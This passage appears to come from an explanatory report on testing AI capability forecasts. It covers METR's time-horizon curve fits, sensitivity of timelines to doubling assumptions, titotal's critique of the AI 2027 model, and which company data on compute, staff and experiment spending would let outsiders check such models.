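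METR also tested how well different curves predicted results they had not been fitted to. For each family of similar tasks, it fitted the curves to the other families and checked their predictions for the one left out. The most accurate version used the same steepness for all AI models, which suggests that estimating a separate steepness for each one adds more noise than information. This test provides stronger evidence than a good fit to the full data, but it doesn't show how accurate the curve would be for tasks much longer than any in the suite.

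The same approach can show which uncertainties matter for a policy. In the proportional model, halving compute growth delayed reaching month-long tasks by 27 months, assuming a starting horizon of 12 hours and a doubling time of seven months. The delay rises to 32 months if the starting horizon is 7.2 hours, which is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 without the public tasks. With the 12-hour start, it falls to 15 months if horizons double every four months, so the change in doubling time affects the delay more than the change in starting horizon.

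A result that barely changes across versions of a model can still be wrong if every version shares the same mistake. For example, all of Tadepalli's simulations leave out shortages of compute for experiments, and drawing more random values for the other inputs would not show how this omission affects the result.

### Independent replication

Other researchers can find mistakes that a model's creators missed. According to Sarma and colleagues, single teams or individuals usually produce the influential forecasting models, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results, find errors in their code or test other assumptions. They compare the field to early climate modelling and recommend that several institutions independent of AI companies do these checks.

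Volunteers have done much of the validation so far. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the computational physicist titotal examined the roughly 300 lines of code behind one of the scenario's forecasts and objected to weak arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, unjustified graphs and the omission of important variables. The AI Futures Project released an updated model shortly before the critique came out, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

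The objection to faster-than-exponential growth is especially important because a forecast can look well grounded in measured horizons even when the assumed curve affects the result more than the data do. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour, the first doubling takes five months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. AI then reaches month-long tasks in 27 months. Starting the horizon at one minute instead, 60 times lower, delays that date by only about 11 months. With a constant five-month doubling time, the same change would delay it by almost 30 months.

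The AI Futures Project replied that its model was imperfect but the "least bad" available. It argued that publishing the model made its reasoning transparent and let others criticise or build on it. titotal wanted a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data before anyone used it to make decisions. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the critique but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

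An imperfect public model is better than a private guess because outsiders can find its faults, but it may still be too inaccurate for a particular decision. A government choosing between two policies needs evidence about how their effects differ, which a forecast of when AI will automate coding doesn't provide.

Careful replication also takes time. *The practical value of flawed models* describes how its author experimented with the code and removed faster-than-exponential growth because it looked suspicious, but missed many of the problems that titotal later found.

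METR's data have received similar attention. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the public results and concludes that they don't show which growth curve is right. A statistician who works with METR agreed with part of its method for calculating 80% horizons and had independently used the same approach. Outsiders can make this kind of check because METR publishes much of its data, but they can't do the same for models that depend on companies' private research records.

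### The data that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that they think AI companies could reasonably share. The table shows how some of these measurements would help test conditional models.

| Data requested | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| Training compute for models released since 2024 | How quickly algorithms are improving |
| Algorithmic efficiency measured at several scales | Whether better algorithms save as much compute in small training runs as in large ones |
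| Research staff by seniority and role | How fast human research effort is growing |
| Spending on experiments, by research area and over time | How much a shortage of chips would slow research |
| Spending on running AI models for research | How much AI contributes to research effort |
| Trials of how a more capable model affects productivity | Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration |
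| Changes in financing costs as capabilities improve | Whether better AI helps companies pay for more compute |

Past yearly figures for compute and staff would be particularly valuable. Outsiders could use them to hindcast an input-based model for each company and to look for years when the two inputs grew at different rates.

There is no public data at all on the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the growth of research effort by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending:

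growth of research effort = sum of (spending share × growth of that input)

The growth rates here are logarithmic. Suppose staff and experimental compute each triple every year, while the compute used to run AI researchers grows 100-fold.

| Share of spending on running AI researchers | Yearly growth of research effort | Productivity gain per index point needed for a self-sustaining acceleration |
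|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.2-fold | 16% |
| 10% | 4.3-fold | 20% |
| 30% | 8.6-fold | 30% |

These thresholds assume that algorithmic efficiency still triples every year. If companies needed much more research effort to achieve that, each unit of effort produced less progress than the original 15% threshold implied. A company could calculate its own share from its accounts, but outside modellers currently have to guess which row applies.
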